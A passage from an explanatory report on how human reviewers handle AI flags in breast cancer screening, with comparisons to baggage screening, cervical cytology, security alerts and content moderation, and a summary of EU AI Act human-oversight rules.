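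The effect of a burst of practice fades over a few dozen images. That is a serious drawback for someone reading 200 mammograms, but less so for the Hungarian reviewers, who each had about 13 AI flags a week. At average Norwegian speeds for ordinary reading and arbitration, 40 practice mammograms would take about 27 minutes and the 13 flags about 29, so the practice would nearly double review time.

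### Giving the arbitrator an AI score

*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) examined whether AI could spare women unnecessary recalls. The researchers took 2,257 examinations from Münster, Germany, in which a consensus conference had decided to recall the woman. The AI software Transpara then scored each suspicious spot. The researchers counted a spot as zero if the software displayed no score for it, and calculated what would have happened if the conference had ignored all such spots.

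This rule would have avoided 592 of 1,969 false-positive recalls (30.1%). But sensitivity, counted by tumour, would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, and the service would have missed cancer in 16 more women. It would have recalled 608 fewer women, or 38 for each additional woman whose cancer it missed. Under the narrower Dutch rule, a human third reader would have avoided a similar number, about 33 recalls for each cancer missed.

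The exchange was much better for masses than for calcifications.

| | All women | Women with masses | Women with calcifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 2,257 | 900 | 660 |
| Tumours the conference had picked out | 295 | 135 | 154 |
| Tumours the AI rule would have lost | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| Additional women with no false alarm | 607 | 202 | 90 |
| Additional women with no false alarm, per tumour lost | 36 | 101 | 9 |

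The figure of 101 is based on only two lost tumours, so it is very uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that arbitrators should be more careful about using a low score as a reason not to recall a woman with calcifications.

No arbitrator used these scores to make a decision. Radiologists who saw the scores might have ignored a zero when the cancer was obvious, or given it too much weight. Kerschke and colleagues also included only women whom the conference had recalled, so the AI could cancel recalls but could not catch a cancer that the conference had dismissed. The software automatically marked only 223 of the 295 tumours, and a person had to notice and click on any of the others to get a score.

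The method would do little for a reviewer who sees only cases flagged by AI, because its benefit came from spots that the AI had not rated as suspicious. Every flagged case contains at least one spot that the same AI has already rated as suspicious. A different AI system might give a more useful second opinion if it made different mistakes.

Some services already show AI results to the people who make the final decision. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German radiologists could see these results at the consensus meeting. But the study had no comparison meetings without the AI results, so it can't show whether having them improved the decisions.

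### Letting the AI arbitrate

An AI system could also cast the deciding vote when two people disagree. Warren and colleagues report that people made all the arbitration decisions in the London study, so it has no results for AI as an arbitrator. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* could give the impression that the AI arbitrated, because it describes the study as a test of AI "in arbitration" and reports that AI fared comparably to humans.

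Dembrower and colleagues' figures from Stockholm allow a rough estimate of what would happen if AI settled disagreements between two radiologists. The radiologists disagreed on 2,490 cases, and the AI flagged 632 of them. Consensus meetings recalled about 508 of the 2,490 women and found about 70 cancers, 61 of them in cases the AI had flagged. If the AI had decided whom to recall, the service would have recalled about 124 more women and missed 9 of the 70 cancers.

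This comparison favours the meetings because it leaves out any cancers that reviewers dismissed there. The reviewers decided not to recall 388 of the women whose disputed cases the AI had flagged. If nine of those women had cancer, the AI would have found as many cancers as the meetings did, though still with more recalls.

### Better information about each flag

Warren and colleagues suggested several improvements to what the arbitrator sees but did not test them. One is to show a confidence score for each mark. Google's system did not display its scores, so a mark just above the operating point looked the same as one far above it.

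The scores would give the reviewer useful information. In live use in Hungary, the lowest-scoring 61% of flags contained only 1 of the 11 additional cancers. In the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, the lowest-scoring third also contained 1 of 11. A reviewer who saw the scores could spend more time on the higher-scoring flags. But a low score could also reassure the reviewer about a real cancer, as low scores may have done for false flags in the eye-tracking experiment.

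Another suggestion is to reduce false marks, because they might distract arbitrators from the correct mark. Google's system made 0.12 false marks per woman without cancer, compared with 1.59 per case for computer-aided detection in an earlier British study. Arbitrators still dismissed many correct flags, so fewer false marks may not be enough.

The German third-reader study suggests that a service could drop some flags for calcifications. None of the cases that the AI flagged only for calcifications scoring below 75 turned out to be cancer. The researchers considered dropping these flags and adding masses that scored just below the cutoff. The AI would then have flagged 107 of the 115 cancers instead of 102, but total flags would have risen from 1,223 to at least 1,759. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other women. Most of the tumours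 that Kerschke and colleagues' rule would have missed were calcifications, which is another reason for caution.

Comparing current mammograms with earlier ones could remove many false flags before they reach the arbitrator. The totals reported by Kelly and colleagues imply that first readers flagged 11.8% of first screens but only about 4.5% of later ones, when earlier images were available. The AI, which looked only at the current images, flagged 7.1% of first screens and about 6.4% of later ones. Women at their first screen differ in other ways, but an AI that could compare images would probably raise fewer false alarms. It might also dismiss slow-growing cancers because they had hardly changed, as the London arbitrators may have done.

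### Telling reviewers what happened to dismissed women

Reviewers hear about false alarms. Reports on women they decided not to recall who turned out to have cancer could balance that feedback and show reviewers which signs they tend to overlook.

Warren and colleagues think that feedback on the AI's predictions and the women's outcomes might help readers interpret the marks. Their arbitrators had trained on cases with known outcomes, but the study had no group without this training, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

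Feedback from real cases would arrive slowly. At the rates Martiniussen and colleagues found in Norway, a reviewer who dismissed 1,000 cases would later hear of about 4 interval cancers and 9 next-round cancers. Most of the next-round cancers would take about two years to appear, or three in the United Kingdom.

Telling reviewers only that a woman had cancer could also mislead them. Martiniussen and colleagues cite a review of interval cancers in women whose earlier recall had been a false alarm. Only 42.9% of the cancers came from the finding that had prompted the recall. Many of the AI's marks in London were also in the wrong place. For the feedback to be useful, a specialist would have to compare the old and new images and show the reviewer where the cancer had been, if it was visible at all, and specialists are already in short supply.

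### Recalling the highest scores directly

A service could prevent wrong dismissals by sending women with very high AI scores straight to further tests. Whether this makes sense depends on who has already read the mammograms. In Hovda and colleagues' Norwegian data, recalling all women with the top 1% of scores would find at most about one cancer for every 2.6 recalls, compared with the usual Norwegian rate of about one in seven. Excluding the cancers that two radiologists had found, the rate would be at most one in 43.

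Direct recall therefore seems more suitable early in the pathway than after two people have already cleared a flagged case. The evidence so far comes from simulations, such as the Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues. EDITH will not test direct recall because it sends these cases to arbitration.

Clinics would also need to know what to look for, but Kelly and colleagues note that the AI did not provide a reason for each recall, which the English screening software required. If new equipment suddenly raised the AI's scores, as happened in Grampian, direct recall could send many healthy women to the clinic before anyone intervened.

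### Another test or another look after dismissal

Some cancers are too hard for any reviewer to recognise on a mammogram. Another kind of scan can find them whether or not the reviewer agrees with the AI. In ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Stockholm, Salim and colleagues invited 3,821 women who had very high AI scores but had not been recalled. About a third agreed to take part, and half of those were offered an MRI scan.

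Of the 559 women who had the scan, 95 had a finding that needed follow-up, 71 had a biopsy and 36 had cancer. Of the cancers, 31 were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm, and only three were known to have spread to the lymph nodes. For 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the AI had given a higher score for underlying risk, or for tissue that could hide a tumour, than for visible signs of cancer, so an arbitrator might have found nothing suspicious on their mammograms.

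Salim and colleagues estimate that about 57 cancers would normally appear over the next screening round in a population large enough to produce 559 women with such high scores. The 36 found by MRI would be 63% of them. That percentage is probably too high, because volunteers may have a higher risk than other women, and some of the 36 cancers might not have appeared that soon. The trial's main outcome, how many women in each group have advanced cancer within 27 months, is a better test, but the 2024 paper covers only the cancers found by MRI.

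The trial included all women with high scores who had not been recalled, so it does not give a separate result for those whom a consensus meeting had dismissed. Cost is another obstacle. Salim and colleagues assume that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. The London arbitrators dismissed AI flags on 2,400 of 45,602 women, so scanning those 2,400 would cost about half as much as the original mammograms.

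Earlier trials also support extra imaging, but they selected women by breast density or age instead. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes DENSE, a Dutch trial in women with extremely dense breasts. Those who had MRI had over 80% fewer interval cancers. In the Japanese trial J-START, adding ultrasound for women in their forties raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and roughly halved interval cancers.

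Martiniussen and colleagues suggest a repeat mammogram after one year for women whose cases are dismissed. This would be cheaper, but they did not test it, and a second mammogram could miss the same hidden tumours as the first.

The option that takes the fewest resources is for someone to look at the same images again. Reviewers who did this in the Scottish GEMINI study found four cancers that arbitrators had dismissed. In the study's main simulated pathway, which also used AI to reduce the number of ordinary readings, the workload would fall by 31% if one person reviewed each extra flag, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. Salim and colleagues plan to test whether radiologists can find the cancers without MRI by re-examining the mammograms from their trial.

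The table ranks the changes by the strength of the evidence that they would help, from strongest to weakest.

| Change | Tested on | Result | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI for women with high AI scores | Women not recalled, in a randomised trial | 36 cancers in 559 scans | Expensive scans, possible overdiagnosis |
| Second look at dismissed cases that AI flags | Arbitrators in a working service, with no comparison group | 4 cancers recovered in Scotland | More review time |
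| Bursts of practice with feedback | Cytologists, airport screeners and other participants | Lower threshold; better discrimination in two of three studies | Practice time, more false alarms |
| AI scores for the arbitrator | Old recalled cases, with no arbitrator using the scores | 30.1% fewer false-positive recalls, but 16 women's cancers missed | Lost cancers, especially calcifications |
| Direct recall of the highest scores | Simulations | More cancers found if every high-scoring cancer counts as detected | False alarms that nobody can stop |
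| AI that compares earlier images | Indirect evidence from first and later screens | Probably fewer false flags | Slow-growing cancers may look harmless |
| Confidence scores and fewer false marks | Indirect evidence from existing flags | Higher scores contain more cancers; effect on arbitrators unknown | False reassurance from low scores |
| Feedback on dismissed cases | Laboratory tasks with immediate feedback, not arbitrators | Effect on arbitrators unknown | Delay, specialist time |
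| Repeat mammogram after one year | Not tested in the Norwegian study that proposed it | Unknown | Extra screens and false alarms |
| AI as arbitrator | Rough calculation from Stockholm | More recalls and fewer known cancers than the meetings | No human check on disputed cases |
| Inserted known cancers | Mostly undergraduates, as first searchers | More hits and false alarms, no clear gain in discrimination | Extra reading, unnecessary recalls |

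## How much of this applies to human review of AI flags in other fields?

Airport screeners, laboratory staff, security analysts and content moderators also review cases that a machine has flagged. The more their work resembles breast screening, the more the results from breast screening apply to them. Five features of breast screening matter most in this comparison.

| Feature | Effect in breast screening | What to expect in a field without it |
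|---|---|---|
| Rare targets (fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer) | Readers want strong evidence before they recall a woman | Where targets are common, reviewers accept more flags, miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms |
| Trained readers who see thousands of cases a year | Ability to tell cancer from normal stays fairly steady while thresholds move | Novices depend more on the machine's marks, right or wrong |
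| A still image, read at the reader's own pace | Few or no extra cancers missed over two hours | Detection falls with time or workload if signals pass quickly or a queue sets the pace |
| A confirming test after recall | A false alarm ends with an answer, so readers can recall doubtful cases | The reviewer's decision is final, so false alarms do more harm and may never come to light |
| Registries that record later cancers | Researchers can count the cancers that reviewers dismissed | Nobody knows what share of targets the reviewer misses, unless the service plants test cases or audits decisions |

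The last column is mostly inference from the experiments in earlier sections. Measurements from three other fields can test parts of it.

### Airport baggage screening

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each might contain a prohibited item. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that suspicious bags go to a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand. This search gives the final reviewer new information, whereas an arbitrator in breast screening mostly looks at the same images again. Screeners also train regularly, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* says that international regulations require this. But the queue of passengers may determine how fast they work, and no registry records the weapons they miss.

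Many airports partly make up for the missing registry with software that adds stored images of fictional threats to the X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three purposes: to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

Suppose the software inserts a fake threat into 1 bag in 50, and 1 bag in a million contains a real one. In a million bags, screeners would see 20,000 fake threats and one real threat, so their sense of how common threats are would come almost entirely from the software. But threats would still be rare enough for the prevalence effect, which *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes in baggage searches where about 2% of images contain a threat.

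The results on session length in baggage security also resemble those from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only one field study. One group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, and the other could work for up to 60 minutes but take breaks whenever they liked. Both groups detected about the same share of the inserted threats. But in the four-month airport trial described earlier, detection fell over a session when the flow of bags was heavy.

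Inserted images may overstate how well screeners would do against a real smuggler. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. In an airport study mentioned earlier, detection never fell below 87%. The tests differed, so the gap is only suggestive. But an undercover tester can choose a bag and a hiding place that make an item hard to see, while software that draws on a fixed library of images does not do this.

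### When a machine selects parts of a cervical smear

In traditional cervical screening, a cytoscreener searches a whole slide for abnormal cells under a microscope. Automated systems can scan the slide first and show the cytoscreener only the 10 or 22 small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. This is flags-only review within a single slide, although the systems tested in the 2000s predate modern AI.

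*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested two of these systems in a randomised trial in Manchester with 72,837 slides. Staff read 24,566 slides only in the ordinary way and 48,271 both in the ordinary way and with an automated system. Staff doing the ordinary readings did not know which slides would also have an automated reading. The more abnormal result determined the woman's care, so a finding by either method could lead to further tests. The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

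| Women with CIN2+ | Automated reading positive | Automated reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Ordinary reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Ordinary reading found 660 cases and automated reading found 608, or 92% as many (95% confidence interval 89% to 95%). If ordinary reading finds 79% of all CIN2+, as earlier research suggests, automated reading finds 6.3 percentage points less. Automated reading raised slightly fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% compared with 96.8%. Ordinary reading would have led to about 250 more examinations of the cervix and found 47 more cases of CIN2+, a trade-off that Kitchener and colleagues considered worthwhile.

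The loss occurred even though a person quickly checked the slides that looked normal on the automated reading. This check seems to have mattered more in the automated pathway, where about 9% of the final abnormal results came from slides that the first reader had passed as normal, compared with 5% in the ordinary pathway. Without the check, the automated pathway would probably have missed more disease.

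Experts then re-examined 61 of the 83 slides on which only ordinary reading had found the disease. In 46 of them, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells and the cytoscreener had missed or misjudged them. In the other 15, the experts saw nothing abnormal in the areas the machine had selected. If the remaining 22 slides split the same way, a machine that always selected the right areas would have raised the total from 608 to about 628, still below the 660 for ordinary reading. Cytoscreeners who recognised everything abnormal on display would instead have raised it to about 671. However, the experts may have recognised the cells more easily because the slides came from women known to have disease.

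The selected areas may have made the task harder. In seven of the 39 missed slides that the experts examined more closely, the abnormal cells were at the edge of the displayed area. On a whole slide, a cytoscreener moves through overlapping areas and can compare a strange cell with its surroundings. Cytoscreeners also read the selected areas faster, at 19 or 20 slides an hour compared with 8 or 9 for whole slides, and many found the work more monotonous, according to Kitchener and colleagues. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the disagreements were spread evenly over the three years of the trial.

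A Scottish trial that Kitchener and colleagues discuss had a more favourable result. It randomised about 110,000 samples to ordinary reading or one of the same two systems, and found high-grade abnormalities in 1.38% of samples with ordinary reading and 1.45% with the system. But nobody read the same slide both ways, and the trial counted abnormal smears instead of confirmed disease, so it was a weaker test of what each method missed.

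One of the Manchester systems could also dismiss whole slides. It marked 22% as needing no further review, and these contained only 10 of the 321 known cases of CIN2+ on the slides it ranked, including 2 of the 222 cases among routine samples. Dismissing the slides least likely to show disease therefore reduced detection much less than narrowing the search within the others. The researchers might have missed some disease on the dismissed slides, since women with two normal readings generally had no further tests.

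These results fit the London arbitration study, in which people dismissed many cancers that the AI had flagged. In both, sensitivity could be no higher than the machine's own, and reviewers lowered it by dismissing a substantial share of the cases or places the machine had correctly flagged.

### Security alerts when most are false

Companies use software to pick out possible attacks from millions of events on their computer networks, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for these systems, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose 1 event in 100,000 is an attack, and a system catches every attack but wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000. There will be about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so about 1% of the alerts will be real. A similar share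 of the AI flags left after double reading in Hungary and Scotland were cancers.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alerts affects the people who review them. Volunteers at an American university judged 50 simulated alerts about accounts used in two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Such an alert might be false because the user had connected through a server abroad. Researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to a set in which either 50% or 86% of the alerts were false, and analysed results for 51 people. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

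| | 25 real and 25 false alerts | 7 real and 43 false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |
| Average time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Most of the apparent drop in judgement in the second row follows from the number of false alerts. The medians in the first group imply that a typical volunteer escalated about 5 of the 25 false alerts, or 21%. At the same rate, a volunteer in the second group would escalate 9 of 43 false alerts along with 6 real ones, so 40% of the escalated alerts would be real. That is not far from the median of 33% or the average of 42%. The two groups therefore seem to have judged individual alerts about equally well.

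The experiment provides only weak evidence that false alarms leave sensitivity unchanged. The second group had seven real alerts to find, and its average sensitivity was lower (69% compared with 78%), though the difference could be due to chance. An 86% false alarm rate is also well below the 99% that some security teams face.

Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) describes an experiment with rarer attacks that did find a loss. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave 33 students 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% had malicious attachments. Students were worse at spotting the attacks when they were rarer. At the 1% rate, each student had only about three attacks to find. The small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain, but its direction matches the laboratory studies on rare targets.

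How reviewers respond to alarms also depends on how accurate they believe the alarms are. The paper on the alert experiment cites earlier research in which people told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it at roughly those rates. People who couldn't check the alarms tended to accept all of them or ignore all of them. In another experiment the paper cites, people trained on sets with 52% real attacks later found more attacks, with fewer false alarms, than people trained on sets with 12%. This gives some support to practising on sets with many targets, although most studies of inserted targets found more false alarms.

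Security teams can also use the airports' solution to missing records. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for inserting synthetic attacks into a security team's work and measuring how accurately its analysts identify and investigate them.

### Reviewing AI flags on AI-made videos

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) measured how people responded to AI flags on AI-generated video advertisements. The setting was commercial quality control, but the task resembles content moderation. Five reviewers checked 120 advertisements and could see the problems that several AI models had flagged. One model looked for scenes that showed the product incorrectly.

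The reviewers accepted 75% of that model's flags, but only 46% of the flags matched the blind labels. One explanation is automation bias. Another is that the people who made the labels had overlooked real defects.

A second test makes the other explanation plausible. A reviewer who had not seen the advertisements before and could not see the AI's flags marked 38% of the scenes that most of the original reviewers had marked as wrong, while the AI had flagged 96% of them. But the original reviewers had seen those flags, so their majority opinion is not an independent standard. Without a test like a biopsy, the researchers could not tell whether the AI had helped the reviewers see real defects or had led them to see defects in harmless scenes.

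### Opponents who can adapt to the filter

Fraudsters can change tactics to avoid being flagged by an AI system, whereas tumours cannot change their appearance in response to one. Suppose a filter flags all 900 attacks of one kind and misses all 100 of another, so its sensitivity is 90%. If half of the first group of attackers switch to the second method, the filter will flag only 450 of the 1,000 attacks, and its sensitivity will fall to 45%. The reviewers will have fewer flags to check and may judge every one correctly, but their results will not show that more attacks are getting through.

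Attackers can look for a system's weaknesses, so sensitivity measured on last year's attacks is less dependable than sensitivity measured on last year's cancers. Changes in mammography equipment can also make an estimate out of date, but they aren't designed to evade detection. The filter may still be useful if the method attackers switch to costs them more or works less often.

Attackers can exploit the reviewer's weaknesses as well as the filter's. Kaspersky reports that Sawyer and Hancock suggested criminals might deliberately attack less often so that people would be less alert. An attacker could also set off many false alarms to overload reviewers.

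A smuggler could also use a decoy, putting a minor prohibited item next to a dangerous one in the hope that the screener would stop searching after finding the minor one. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reviews evidence that finding one target makes people less likely to report a second. Radiologists can also miss obvious things they are not looking for. When researchers added a picture of a gorilla to lung scans, only 4 of 24 radiologists reported it.

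A field with opponents therefore needs testers who try to get past both the filter and the reviewer, as well as stored test cases. It also needs people to check a random sample of unflagged cases often, because a new method of attack may spread within days.

### Decisions that no later test can check

Cancer registries record many of the cancers that screening misses, because most dangerous tumours eventually cause symptoms. But a content moderator who dismisses a flag on a threatening post may never find out whether the decision was right. Even if nobody acts on the threat, the post might have broken the rules or frightened its target. People whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal, while those harmed by a post that stays up may not know that anybody reviewed it. Moderators would then hear mostly complaints about wrong removals, much as radiologists hear more about false alarms than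 about missed cancers. This could likewise make moderators less willing to accept flags.

A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision can provide a partial check. Suppose two reviewers examine the same posts, each finds 40 violations, and 32 of these are the same. If their errors are independent, the estimated total is

40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50

so each reviewer has found 80% of the violations. But people tend to miss the same difficult cases. If there were another 14 violations that both had overlooked, the true total would be 64 - 16 of them missed by both, instead of the 2 that independent errors would produce - and each reviewer's sensitivity would be 63%. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than a registry, and two people trained on the same examples could agree on the same mistake.

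Some judgements also have no objective answer. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, but whether a post is hateful depends partly on how a platform words its rules. In such fields, accuracy may mean agreement with an expert panel, and a decision that was correct can count as an error after the rules change.

### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and watch for signs of malfunction. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,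 training and authority.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles double reading, except that the two people check only the system's matches.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Leaseurope reports that the new dates depend on the type of system.

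| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | Medical devices, machinery, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

An AI system for mammography that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Many systems that generate security or moderation alerts may not count as high-risk, and the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

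Article 14 does not set a minimum sensitivity for the human reviewer, a limit on false flags or a required number of unflagged cases to check. The London arbitrators had trained on the AI's output and were free to overrule it, but they still dismissed its correct flags for 93 women with cancer. Being able to overrule the AI also does not help with cases the reviewer never sees.
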